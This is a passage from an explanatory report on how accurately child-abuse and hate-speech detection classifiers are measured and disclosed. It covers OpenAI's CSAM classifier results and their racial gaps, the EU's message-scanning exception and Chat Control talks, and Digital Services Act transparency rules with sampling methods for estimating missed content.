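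Overlap between the training and test images can inflate offline results. Abuse images often come in series that show the same child in the same room. If a series is split between the training and test sets, a classifier can score well by recognising the room. The card has a section on deduplication, which removes repeated images, but two different photographs of one child are not duplicates. A stricter precaution is to keep all the images from a series in the same set.

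ROOST says the card reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. The evidence therefore does not support relying on it for video.

The classifier also gives a separate signal that an image may be AI-generated. Investigators can use this to decide which images to examine first, since a photograph of a real child may lead to a rescue. Flagging a real photograph as AI-generated is the more serious error because it could delay help for a child who is being abused, whereas the opposite error loses an investigator some time.

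### What 48% fewer flags means

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). It also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second result follows from the first, because if the number of correct flags stays the same while total flags fall by 48%, precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

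Suppose the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Precision would rise from 10% to 19%, and wrong flags would fall from 900 to 420. Reviewers would have less to check and would see fewer users' harmless photographs, but the new tool would find no more abuse. The 48% figure also doesn't show how good either tool is, since it would be the same if precision had risen from 40% to 77%.

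Images that both tools missed may not appear in the comparison. In 2025, OpenAI said its experts reviewed content only when a classifier had flagged it. If the evaluation followed the same rule, nobody looked at the images that neither tool flagged.

Testers could still roughly estimate the number of abusive uploads from the overlap between the tools. Suppose each tool found 100 abusive images, and 80 of these were the same. The new tool would then have caught 80% of what the old one caught. If it also caught 80% of all abusive uploads, there would be 125 of them, and the two tools together would have found 120. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because classifiers trained on similar pictures tend to miss the same images.

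The "existing tool" in Newsroom America's account may be Thorn's classifier, which OpenAI was using a year earlier. Even if it is, the result compares the two tools only at particular thresholds and on one company's traffic, so it would not show that OpenAI's is better in general. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that the images came from ChatGPT and that results may differ on other services.

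Three companies tried the classifier early, and each reported a different measure. At fal, which hosts image-generation models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This precision depends on fal's mix of uploads as well as on the classifier, so another platform can't use it to predict how many wrong flags to expect. With a recall of 85%, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 30,000 to reach 72% precision if one image in 10,000 were abusive, but only 1 in 300 if one image in 100 were.

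At invideo AI, which makes video-creation software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This figure only approximates precision, because the decision to ban someone also depends on the company's rules. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. That figure is recall for one kind of material, and it doesn't measure how many harmless cartoons the classifier would flag.

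### Missed images of Black children

OpenAI also reported results by the estimated age, race and sex of the children. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups.

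Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even if the figure came from only 31 images, of which the classifier caught 19, the true rate would probably lie between 44% and 76%, still below the rate for every other group. However, this calculation assumes that the images are independent. If most of them came from two or three series, one difficult series could lower the result for the whole group.

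The training data may have contained too few images of Black children, or the images in this group may have been darker or of poorer quality. The classifier also does worse on the youngest children, so if a larger share of the images tagged as Black showed very young children, age would explain part of the racial gap. The racial tags are estimates, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance.

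OpenAI could investigate the misses by comparing children of the same age, counting the training images in each group and examining the scores. If abuse images of Black children score above harmless images of Black children but below the threshold, lowering the threshold would catch many of the missed images. The lower threshold would have to apply to every upload, since a platform does not know the child's race, so it would also wrongly flag more harmless images in all groups. If abusive and harmless images of Black children get similar scores, OpenAI would need to retrain the classifier, probably on different data.

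The result does not show that OpenAI's classifier works less well for Black children than Thorn's or Google's. Rodriguez and colleagues expect to find similar biases in other products, because researchers have documented them in text moderation and image filtering. They also expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently. A platform might make up for one product's misses by adding another, but only if the two miss different children, and the platform would need comparable figures for both to know that.

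### Why outsiders cannot repeat the tests

OpenAI's ordinary moderation service is open to any developer, but its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. Only approved organisations can use the new image classifier, and ROOST says they must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. This requirement makes sense for a platform, but most university researchers have no such system.

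Approved users can measure precision on their own uploads, as fal did, but measuring recall requires a collection of confirmed abuse images. They could estimate the false-positive rate by running harmless images through the classifier, if OpenAI's terms and limits allow it. For a useful test, they would need difficult examples such as family and medical photographs, which are private.

It may also be hard to tell how long the published figures will apply. OpenAI calls the model "omni-moderation-csam-latest" in its developer guide. If "latest" works as it does in the name of OpenAI's general moderation model, a customer could start using a retrained classifier without noticing, and the published recall of 61.3% might then be too high or too low.

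Without an independent test, the unfavourable results are easier to believe than the favourable ones, because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate how often its classifier misses abuse of Black children. It did have a reason to choose a comparison that made the classifier look efficient, although nothing suggests that the 48% figure is wrong.

### Could error rates help offenders?

The case for secrecy is stronger here than for text filters. Anyone could try thousands of spellings on Perspective until one got through, but a person with abuse images risks arrest with each failed attempt. A published account of a classifier's weaknesses would give offenders information they would otherwise have to risk prison to get, and only one of them would have to read it and pass it on. Those who used it successfully could circulate images that harm the victim again each time someone sees them. On this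 view, companies should give error rates to customers in confidence and tell the public nothing.

François and colleagues answer with a principle from computer security, where engineers broadly agree that relying only on secrecy does more harm than good because attackers find weaknesses anyway. These engineers prefer "defence in depth", in which an attacker who gets past one safeguard still faces others. A platform can combine a classifier with hash matching, user reports and checks on suspicious accounts. If its staff know which kinds of images the classifier handles poorly, they can send those images to human reviewers or strengthen another safeguard.

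The comparison with computer security has limits. A software company can often repair a flaw soon after learning of it, while a classifier may still have the same gap after months of retraining. Security engineers also keep many details secret, at least until they fix the problem. The principle more clearly supports telling customers about a weakness than telling everyone.

For error rates, though, the reply is convincing, because an average is of very little use to an offender, who can't tell from it whether a particular image will get through. With a recall of 61.3%, ten images would all escape detection less than once in 10,000 attempts if the classifier's errors were independent. Similar images tend to share errors, so his chances would be better, but he would still be taking a large risk.

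Details that help someone choose or alter a particular image are more dangerous. The table shows roughly how the risk varies and who could receive each kind of information.

| Information | Use to an offender | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, false-positive rate and sample sizes, including results by age, race and sex | Very little | Everyone |
| Sources of training data, definitions of abuse and dates of model updates | Very little | Everyone |
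| File formats or kinds of material that the classifier handles badly | Some, until the developer fixes the problem | Customers at once, the public later |
| The threshold that a named platform uses | Helps in choosing a platform | An auditor or regulator |
| Specific edits that defeat the classifier | Can be copied directly | The developer and trusted testers |
| Model weights | Allow unlimited trials with no risk of a report | A trusted testing body |

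It is harder to judge whether OpenAI should have said publicly that it has not tested the classifier on video. An offender might try to exploit that statement, though it doesn't show that the classifier fails on video. Without the warning, a small company might rely on the classifier alone to check its videos. OpenAI could have told only approved customers, but with enough of them the information would probably have leaked.

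### Liability and the risk of going first

Rodriguez and colleagues describe fear of criticism or liability as a major obstacle to transparency. If the classifier missed images of a Black child, the family's lawyer could cite the model card to show that OpenAI knew about the gap, whereas a company that had never measured recall by race could say it did not know. Fear of lawsuits can therefore discourage companies from running tests that would reveal a problem.

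Keeping error rates private only partly protects a company from liability, because a court can order it to hand over internal results and might consider a failure to test negligent in itself. In US federal courts, an injured person generally can't prove negligence by pointing to safety improvements a company made after the accident, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. Legislators could protect published error rates in the same way. But this would deprive victims of useful evidence, so the protection should perhaps apply only to companies that publish complete results and work to fix the weaknesses they find.

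The first company to publish error rates also takes a commercial risk. François and colleagues call this "a tragedy of first movers", in which nobody wants to publish imperfect figures when competitors have published none. A recall of 61.3% looks bad by itself, but a rival's recall for the same children might be higher or lower. The rival can stay silent and let customers assume that its product has no such problem.

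OpenAI risked less by publishing its error rates than a vendor that depends on selling its classifier would. Jigsaw, which was unusually open about Perspective, also gave its tool away. But price is evidently not the only factor in a company's willingness to disclose. Google also offers its Content Safety API free to approved organisations, yet Rodriguez and colleagues wrote on 24 November that other developers of these models still published no model cards.

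ROOST puts mild pressure on developers to disclose information about their classifiers through Coop, its free tool for reviewing and reporting content. Coop includes a model card for every outside classifier it supports and leaves fields empty if the developer hasn't supplied the information. Customers could also refuse to buy classifiers without published error rates, but they have little bargaining power because so few products are available. A regulator could remove the disadvantage of publishing first by requiring every vendor to publish the same measurements on the same day.

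François is ROOST's president and co-wrote both the April article calling for model cards and the November article praising OpenAI's model card. Her organisation benefits if people use OpenAI's classifier through Coop. But she argued for disclosure before the release, and the November article highlights the most damaging figure in the card.

### A test server that keeps the images

According to ROOST, OpenAI's own card calls for shared, independent tests. François and colleagues propose a way to run them without giving developers any images. A trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF would keep a collection of verified material on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers, and the server would run each one on the same images. It would return error rates by type of content, demographic group and origin, in a standard format that developers could copy into a model card. Hospitals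 and researchers already use similar arrangements for sensitive medical data.

The classifier has to run on the server that holds the test images, because sending them to a company's API would give the company the illegal material that the arrangement is meant to keep from it. Developers would therefore have to trust the testing body with their model, which may be their most valuable trade secret. They could submit the model as a sealed program that staff can run but not inspect, and the body could promise to delete it afterwards.

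The collection would need harmless images as well as abusive ones. Without them, a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The harmless images should include kinds that classifiers wrongly flag in practice, such as family photographs, medical images and pornography with young-looking adults. Parents or patients could donate some of these, but the testing body would have to protect the donated images almost as carefully as the abuse images.

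The source of the abuse images would also matter. OpenAI trained its classifier on NCMEC's cases, so a test on other NCMEC cases might favour it over a product trained on British police data. The body could reduce this advantage by using images from several countries and reporting the results for each source separately. It would also have to replace some of the images periodically and limit how often developers could submit a model, since anyone who sees enough scores can gradually adjust a classifier to suit the test. Testers in other fields already use hidden data in this way.

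Comparing classifiers at only one threshold each would be misleading, because one developer might have set its threshold to catch more abuse and another to avoid wrong flags. The server should report recall at several false-positive rates. Each platform could then use these figures and its own estimate of how common abuse images are to work out how many flags its reviewers would have to check. The results would apply only to the version submitted, so customers would also need evidence that they were getting that version.

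Nobody would need to look at the images again once experts had labelled them. This matters to the people they show, who never agreed to the images being used for testing. Some might still object to any further use, so the testing body ought to consult survivors before choosing the images.

ROOST has started a research project, led by its scientific fellow Rebecca Portnoff, on the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. ROOST hopes to work with OpenAI and other companies on it. The project could establish what a fair comparison should measure even before a closed server exists.

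### Legal permission to test

OpenAI has asked governments to give this kind of work clearer legal protection. It supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it said would protect responsible efforts to detect, classify and reduce harmful AI-generated content. But a state law can't lift the federal ban on possessing CSAM, so testers in New York would still need protection from Congress or an arrangement with a body legally allowed to hold the images.

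In November 2025, the British government proposed an exemption for a related kind of test. Its amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill was meant to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations, such as the IWF, to check whether an AI model can generate abuse images. Without an exemption, a tester who gets a model to produce such an image may have committed a crime. Developers therefore had to wait for abuse images to appear online to be sure that their safeguards had failed.

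That proposal concerned models that create images. Measuring a detector's error rate requires confirmed abuse images, including photographs of real children, and permission to generate images during a test does not provide access to them. A law on testing detectors could still be quite narrow, because NCMEC and the IWF already hold suitable images. It would only have to make clear that both may run other organisations' software on their images and publish the results.

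## The EU's law on scanning private messages for child abuse

OpenAI published its classifier's error rates voluntarily, but in the European Union, companies that scan private messages for child abuse have had to report their errors since 2021 as a condition of scanning. The companies count errors so differently that nobody can tell from their reports how often the software is wrong. EU lawmakers are now negotiating a permanent law without that information.

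### A temporary exception with conditions

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. It did not cover webmail and messaging apps until December 2020, and by then some of these services were already scanning for abuse material. To let them continue, the EU adopted a temporary exception in July 2021, which permits scanning but does not require it.

The conditions appear in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2026), which reprints the exception with proposed changes marked. A company must use the least intrusive technology available and consult a data protection authority before introducing a tool. If the software flags a new image or a conversation that looks like grooming (an adult approaching a child for sex), a person must confirm the suspicion before the company reports it. The tools must be "sufficiently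 reliable", meaning they limit errors "to the maximum extent possible". The exception sets no maximum error rate and requires no independent test.

Each company must also publish a yearly report stating how much data it processed, how many cases it found, how many users complained, what came of their complaints, and the "numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" for each technology. The law does not define the ratio, so companies can choose what to divide by. Companies also don't have to report how much abuse they missed. A company could therefore improve its reported error figures by raising its threshold for flagging material, which would let more abuse through.

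### What five companies reported

Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a French social app popular with teenagers, filed reports for 2023 and 2024. The table reproduces the error ratios from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

| Company | What it counted as an error | What it divided by | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
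| Google | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm | All hash matches | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) |
| Yubo | Flagged cases on which moderators took no action | All flagged cases | 20% | 13% |
| Meta | Removals and account actions that it reversed | All items it acted on | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) |
| LinkedIn | Account restrictions that it reversed | Appeals against restrictions | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) |
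| Microsoft | No ratio, because it said it had too little data | – | – | – |

Google and Yubo counted flags that their own staff rejected, while Meta and LinkedIn counted decisions that they later reversed. Meta's figure looks far better than Yubo's, but the two aren't directly comparable. LinkedIn reported 0%, but both the numerator and the denominator were zero. The law requires separate figures for each technology, and none of the companies gave them.

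The Commission had found similar inconsistencies in its first report, in December 2023. It adopted a standard reporting form in November 2024, but the companies did not use it for these reports, arguing that it came too late in the reporting period.

The most serious gap concerns new material. Google and Yubo both reported using AI classifiers to look for it, but Google's error ratio covers only hash matching, which finds copies of known images. Only Yubo, which identified fewer than 8,000 cases a year, gave an error figure for the more disputed kinds of detection. That figure appears to describe mainly grooming, so it is weak evidence of how well any classifier recognises new images.

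Meister (2025), in *Provider "reports on the processing of personal data"*, asked the Commission on 4 December 2025 for the companies' own reports. The Commission released all ten, but only after missing its original deadline and then an extended one.

The law also required the Commission to assess whether the exception was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits justified the intrusion into people's privacy. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, quotes the Commission as conceding that the "available data are insufficient" to judge. He concludes that making the exception permanent on this basis would violate the principles of EU lawmaking. The missing data do not show that the scanning is disproportionate, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a limit on privacy to be necessary,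 so the lack of evidence is a bigger problem for those who want to scan.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a company scans 10 million harmless images and a few thousand abusive ones. Its software flags 1,000 images, of which 600 are abusive and 400 harmless, and the company removes them all. Of the 400 people whose harmless images it removed, 40 appeal, and the company restores 30 images.

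| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate, as Meta calculates it | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 400 / 10,000,000 | 0.004% |

The three results describe the same software on the same day. If the company made its appeal form harder to find, so that only 20 people appealed and 15 got their images back, its reversal rate would halve to 1.5% even though the software had not improved. Google and Yubo tried to measure the share of flags that were wrong, which is not a false-positive rate either. That share equals one minus precision, so it depends on how common abuse is on the service.

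Yubo's error rate depends heavily on how it is measured. In 2023, its moderators took no action on 20% of flagged cases, a figure that mostly reflects software mistakes the moderators caught. Yubo also suspended 7,720 accounts that year and restored about 50 after appeals, so its error rate by Meta's method would have been about 0.6%. That rate reflects mistakes that the moderators missed and users got corrected.

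Users appealed about 7% of the actions Meta took in 2023, and Meta reversed 4.6% of the appealed actions. If the unchallenged actions had been wrong equally often, Meta would have made about 164,000 mistakes, rather than the 11,600 it reversed. The true number could be lower, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. But some innocent people will be too ashamed to appeal or will open another account instead, and Meta may also have rejected some justified appeals.

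Reversals can also include cases where the software was right. If someone hijacks an account and posts abuse images from it, the company should remove the images and return the account to its owner. Meta's method might count the returned account as an error, while Google's would count the same flag as correct because a reviewer would confirm that the image showed abuse.

### What reached the police

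National authorities could in principle show what happens after a company reports someone, because the exception requires EU countries to publish how many reports they receive, how many children they identify and how many offenders their courts convict. But the European Commission found these figures incomplete too. Poland counted 145 reports in 2022, while NCMEC, which forwards most of the reports, listed 235,310 for the country. Portugal supplied no figures on reports. Germany said it could not supply its own statistics because it saw no legal basis for voluntary detection.

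Only Belgium stated how many reports were good enough to investigate, 4,284 in 2024, but it did not give the total number of reports for that year. Denmark counted 10,918 reports and 2,097 new cases in 2024. The share of wrong reports cannot be calculated from these figures, because several reports can concern the same person and police may lack the staff or evidence to pursue a correct one. Sweden added that some reports describe conduct that is not a crime under Swedish law.

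The number of children identified is just as hard to interpret. Austria received 18,276 reports in 2024 and identified six children from NCMEC's reports. Many reports concern old images of children whom police elsewhere have already identified, so the figure of six may understate the reports' value. Germany listed 19,344 children, but this number includes victims of abuse unrelated to the internet.

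These statistics don't measure the harm to people whose accounts were hijacked, as in the roughly 2,300 cases that prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to investigate in 2024. The software was probably right about the images. The rule that a person must confirm new material would not have protected the account owners, because the reviewer would have seen real abuse. To detect the hijacking, a company would have to look for other signs, such as a login from an unfamiliar device.

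According to Wilde, a prosecutor also had to read each of these referrals before dropping it, and the state has thirteen prosecutors for this work. In 2025 they completed about 11,600 investigations against identified suspects and 3,200 against unidentified ones. Wilde warns that a general duty to scan would send more referrals to an office already at capacity. More accurate image classifiers would not reduce the number of referrals from hijacked accounts.

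### How the exception lapsed and returned

The exception was due to end on 3 April 2026. The Commission proposed extending it by two years, but the Parliament wanted to extend it only to August 2027 and narrow its scope. Talks with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, failed. In late March the Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026).

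In Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool's joke* (2026), 247 organisations condemned the failure to extend the exception. The lapse left companies unsure whether they could continue scanning, though it did not explicitly outlaw it. IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* points to a similar period of uncertainty in late 2020, when reports about EU accounts fell by 58% in 18 weeks. In 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they remained committed to voluntary detection, so the effect may have been smaller this time.

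The old law had expired and couldn't be extended, so the Council had to propose its text as a new regulation. The EU adopted it in July, and it runs from the 31st of that month until 3 April 2028. It exempts apps with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). This encryption prevents the company that runs the app from reading messages that pass through its servers.

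The exemption limits how much abuse the scanning can find. EU-related reports to NCMEC from chat, messaging and e-mail services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes the overall decline in reports partly to services adopting end-to-end encryption and no longer scanning.

### Negotiating a permanent law

The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022. Critics call it "Chat Control" because it would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about whether companies could voluntarily scan for new abuse material and grooming, and whether a judge had to approve detection aimed at particular people.

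The Parliament wants compulsory detection orders against suspects and opposes making voluntary scanning of everyone's messages permanent. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Parliament insists on a judge's approval, while the Council and the Commission disagree. After talks on 29 September, the Irish presidency of the Council said it had no mandate to accept the Parliament's model for private messages. Alexandersson (2026) explains in *Chat Control 2* that some EU governments oppose orders against specific users, while others oppose orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning.

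The Irish presidency then drafted a new compromise. It would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to a leaked document described in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the user's device before encrypting it. *The EU is sneaking mass surveillance through the backdoor* (Fazi, 2026), an opinion column opposing the law, reports that another leaked draft would let an administrative authority, without going to court, order a service to scan all its users' messages.

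The governments' ambassadors were due to vote on 2 December on a mandate for further negotiations, not on the law itself (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). They met that day, but the result does not appear to be public. The next talks with the Parliament are scheduled for 8 December.

### Would better data settle the argument?

The IWF's strongest argument for looking for new material is that somebody has to find an image before it can be added to a hash list and software can search for copies. The IWF confirmed abuse material in a record 312,030 reports in 2025, 7% more than the year before. It also disputes the term "mass surveillance", since software examines the messages and nobody reads them unless the software flags something.

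Many scientists argued in an open letter of September 2025 that no filter could search hundreds of millions of people's messages with acceptable accuracy. Muffett reproduces the claim in *it is simply not feasible to perform detection of known and new*. Nearly 600 researchers signed a further letter against the plans before the December meeting.

The scientists' concern is well founded for new material. Microsoft scanned 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as abuse material, fewer than three in a million. A classifier that wrongly flagged only one harmless item in 100,000 would flag about 117,000 harmless items at that volume. Human reviewers could keep most of these from reaching the police, but only by looking at thousands of people's private pictures.

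The scientists' claim about accuracy is harder to defend for known material. Google's reviewers rejected only about 1% of its hash matches in 2023 and even fewer in 2024. These figures come from one company, whose own staff judged the matches, and they don't show how many altered copies the software missed.

Other objections would remain even if the software made no errors. The German Bar Association argues that companies should search private messages only with a judge's order, based on concrete suspicion against a particular person, and only for known material. In its view, scanning everyone without suspicion does not become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily.

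Survivors of abuse have their own principled objection. The Phoenix 11, a group of people whose childhood abuse was recorded and circulated, wrote *We Are Those Children* in 2023 in response to an earlier letter from scientists. They write that, as far as they can tell, the scientists had not consulted survivors. A debate about only false alarms can easily overlook the children in the images, whose privacy each new viewer violates again.

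The dispute about known material is therefore mainly about principle. Better data would matter more for new images and grooming, because some lawmakers might accept scanning for them if it produced few wrong flags and led police to many children still in danger. Neither supporters nor opponents can currently show whether it does. Data could also change what each side asks for. If most wrongful referrals came from hijacked accounts, for example, lawmakers could require companies to check for hijacking before reporting anyone.

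### Testing before deployment

Wilde argues that the law should treat known and new material separately. Software that looks for known images can be checked against experts' earlier confirmation of what the images show, but no such confirmation exists for new ones. Wilde proposes requiring companies to have a credible validation plan before they deploy detection of new material.

Access to the database of known abuse material is also restricted. Wilde points out that independent researchers have had to test hash-matching tools on substitute images because they cannot use the real database. Companies often cite an error rate of one in a trillion for PhotoDNA, a widely used tool, but nobody has published the method behind this figure.

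Wilde's case against detecting new material goes further than the proposal for a validation plan. Wilde argues that nobody can establish the accuracy of such software in advance, even in principle. If so, no plan could be credible, and requiring one would amount to a ban. But this overstates the difficulty, because developers can hold back confirmed images from training, as OpenAI did, and measure how many the classifier finds. Those images are new to the classifier even though experts know what they show.

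A test of this kind cannot include next year's material, which may look different. Wilde cites work on a similar problem by the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who estimated what share of animals belong to species nobody has yet observed. They divided the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of animals seen. If testers sorted 10,000 confirmed abuse images by type and found 200 types that occurred only once, about 2% of further images would belong to types missing from the sample. Lawmakers would learn roughly how much the test leaves out, but not what the missing types look like. The estimate also assumes that the mix of images stays the same, but offenders change their methods to avoid detection.

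Detection is difficult even in material that police have already seized. Prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia found false-positive rates of 5% to 7% in research classifiers built to search such material, which sometimes flagged pictures of flowers. The developers chose to accept more false alarms to miss less evidence, so a messaging service would set a higher threshold. But a 5% rate across Microsoft's 11.7 billion items would produce about 585 million wrong flags a year, so the rate would have to be many thousands of times lower to be practical.

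A credible plan could fix the model version and threshold in advance, then test them on abuse images that police confirmed after the developer had finished training. Testers would also have to run about 300,000 harmless images through the classifier without a single wrong flag to be 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 100,000. Those images should resemble what people send privately, such as pictures that teenagers take of themselves. The plan should also state which results would stop deployment, since a company that has already built a tool will be tempted to excuse a bad result.

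The Commission's 2022 proposal contains no comparable requirement. It sets stricter conditions for more intrusive searches, such as shorter time limits on orders to look for grooming. But Wilde notes that the proposal's reliability standard is a single sentence, which repeats the temporary exception's wording and applies equally to known images, new images and grooming. The proposal would also create an EU centre to offer companies detection tools. Before listing a tool, the centre would have to seek opinions from its technical committee and the EU's data protection board, but no one would have to measure the tool's error rates to give an opinion.

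Reporting could improve before the permanent law is in place. Under the Council's June draft of the renewed exception, companies would have to file their first reports within six months of its taking effect, by the end of January 2027, and the Commission would have to set a new standard form. The form could ask for the number of flags from each technology, how many of those flags reviewers confirmed, how many decisions the company reversed, and whether the reason was a wrong flag or a hijacked account. Companies that review their flags should already have most of these numbers. To estimate how much the software misses, they would have to search a sample of unflagged messages, which would mean reading the private messages of people whom nobody suspects.

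## EU rights of access for researchers and for people whose posts are flagged

The EU's rules on message scanning require error figures but don't define an error. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has the same flaw, but it also provides ways to get information beyond those figures. Large platforms must pay for yearly audits, regulators can order them to explain their algorithms, and researchers can apply for non-public data. People whose posts a classifier has flagged also have rights, some under the DSA and some under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

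The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that those three services joined about 25 others on the list and have until the end of December 2026 to comply. Companies such as Hive supply classifiers to platforms but are not platforms themselves, so researchers can normally reach their models only through a platform that uses them.

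### What platforms must tell the public

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must report every six months and give separate figures for each official EU language. Turkish and Arabic are not official EU languages, so platforms can omit figures for them, even though millions of people in the EU speak them.

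Article 17 of the Digital Services Act normally requires a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, to tell the user the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automated means. The platform does not have to disclose the classifier's score or the threshold for action. Platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database. Anyone can use the database to count a platform's automated removals, but not to check whether they were correct, because it does not include the posts.

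Under Article 37, an independent firm audits each large platform every year. The platform chooses and pays the firm, though the fee may not depend on the result. Auditors see internal material that the public does not, but they mainly check whether the company obeyed the law, which sets no minimum accuracy. A platform with an inaccurate classifier could therefore comply with Article 15 if it reported the classifier's errors honestly. The latest audits and the platforms' own risk assessments came out at the end of November 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call such documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and have built a searchable library of them.

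### Four error rates for one filter

Platforms began using a common reporting template in early 2026. Wei and colleagues had found that a draft of it called for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate" without further guidance. A shared template does little to make the figures comparable if each company calculates them differently, because the results can vary widely with the method. For example, a ten-keyword filter that Wei and colleagues ran over 1.7 million news comments removed about 57,000, of which about 33,000 were toxic, and missed another 67,000 toxic ones.

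| What a company might call its error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments that the filter removed | 24,000 / 1,600,000 | 1.5% |
| All comments that it judged wrongly | 91,000 / 1,700,000 | 5.4% |
| Removals that were wrong | 24,000 / 57,000 | 42% |
| Toxic comments that it missed | 67,000 / 100,000 | 67% |

Some companies might also count only the decisions they reversed on appeal, as Meta does for message scanning. Two platforms that both reported precision could still differ in what they counted as harmful, for example if one had lawyers judge whether a post was illegal and the other had moderators apply its house rules. The results also depend on the test data, since posts that users have reported contain much more hate than posts in general. Outsiders can't correct for these differences without the underlying data. ADL's *Platform Transparency Reports*, a 2023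 review of nine large platforms, found no way to verify the companies' reports independently, and the DSA's public reports do not solve that problem by themselves.

Wei and colleagues argue that the DSA should be read as requiring both precision and recall because it has to balance different rights. Precision reflects how well a platform respects freedom of expression, and recall reflects how well it protects people from discrimination. They also cite a warning in the expert guidelines behind the EU's AI Act that accuracy may be the wrong measure for some uses. The argument is sensible, but no court appears to have adopted it, and platforms have an obvious reason to prefer a reading that lets them publish only one favorable figure.

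### Estimating misses from a few thousand posts

Companies might object that measuring recall is too expensive. The objection has a legal basis, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business and a reporting duty must be proportionate. Wei and colleagues answer it with stratified sampling, which concentrates labelling where uncertainty is greatest.

A second classifier scores every unflagged post, and the tester sorts the posts into bins by score. People label a small pilot sample from each bin. The tester then takes further samples, mostly from bins that are large or contain a real mixture of hateful and harmless posts. The best number of labels for a bin is proportional to

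N × √(p × (1 − p)),

where N is the number of posts in the bin and p is the share that are hateful. Finally, the tester multiplies each bin's hateful share by its size and adds up the results to estimate the total number of misses.

Suppose a platform's classifier has correctly flagged 4,300 hateful posts and left a million posts unflagged.

| Bin | Posts | Hateful share | Missed posts | Labels needed |
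|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 900,000 | 0.1% | 900 | about 3,840 |
| Middle scores | 90,000 | 2% | 1,800 | about 1,700 |
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | about 620 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.57% | 5,700 | about 6,160 |

Recall is 4,300 / (4,300 + 5,700), or 43%. With about 6,160 labels, the tester can estimate the number of misses to within 20%, which puts recall between 39% and 49%. A simple random sample would need about 16,800 labels for the same precision.

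A poor or biased second classifier doesn't distort the estimate, because the estimate relies only on human judgements. But a poor one sorts the posts badly, so the tester needs more labels. Real savings are smaller than in this example. In the simulation on news comments, the best designs saved up to half the labels. Bins with equal numbers of comments worked better than bins of equal score width, and too many bins wasted effort on pilot samples.

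Wei and colleagues then used the method to look for personal attacks in December 2022 comments from six Reddit forums. They labelled 400 visible comments per forum, and estimated that stratified sampling would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling. Moderators and software together had removed at most 9.9% of the personal attacks in r/politics and at most 83.6% in r/legaladvice. The true shares could be lower because the researchers could not read the removed comments and had to count every one as an attack. Moderators in r/legaladvice also remove many comments for being off topic. If only a tenth of the comments removed there were attacks, the share of attacks removed would be about 34%.

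The margins of error that Wei and colleagues give for Reddit look too narrow. They estimate that 7% of visible r/politics comments are attacks, plus or minus 0.6 points, but their own sample-size calculation implies a margin of about 2 points for 400 labels. With that wider margin, the upper limit on recall would be between 8% and 14%. The gap between the two forums is too large for this difference to matter, but a regulator comparing two similar platforms would need many more labels.

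The removed comments are missing, which is a more basic problem. The platform has them, and researchers can request them under Article 40 of the DSA.

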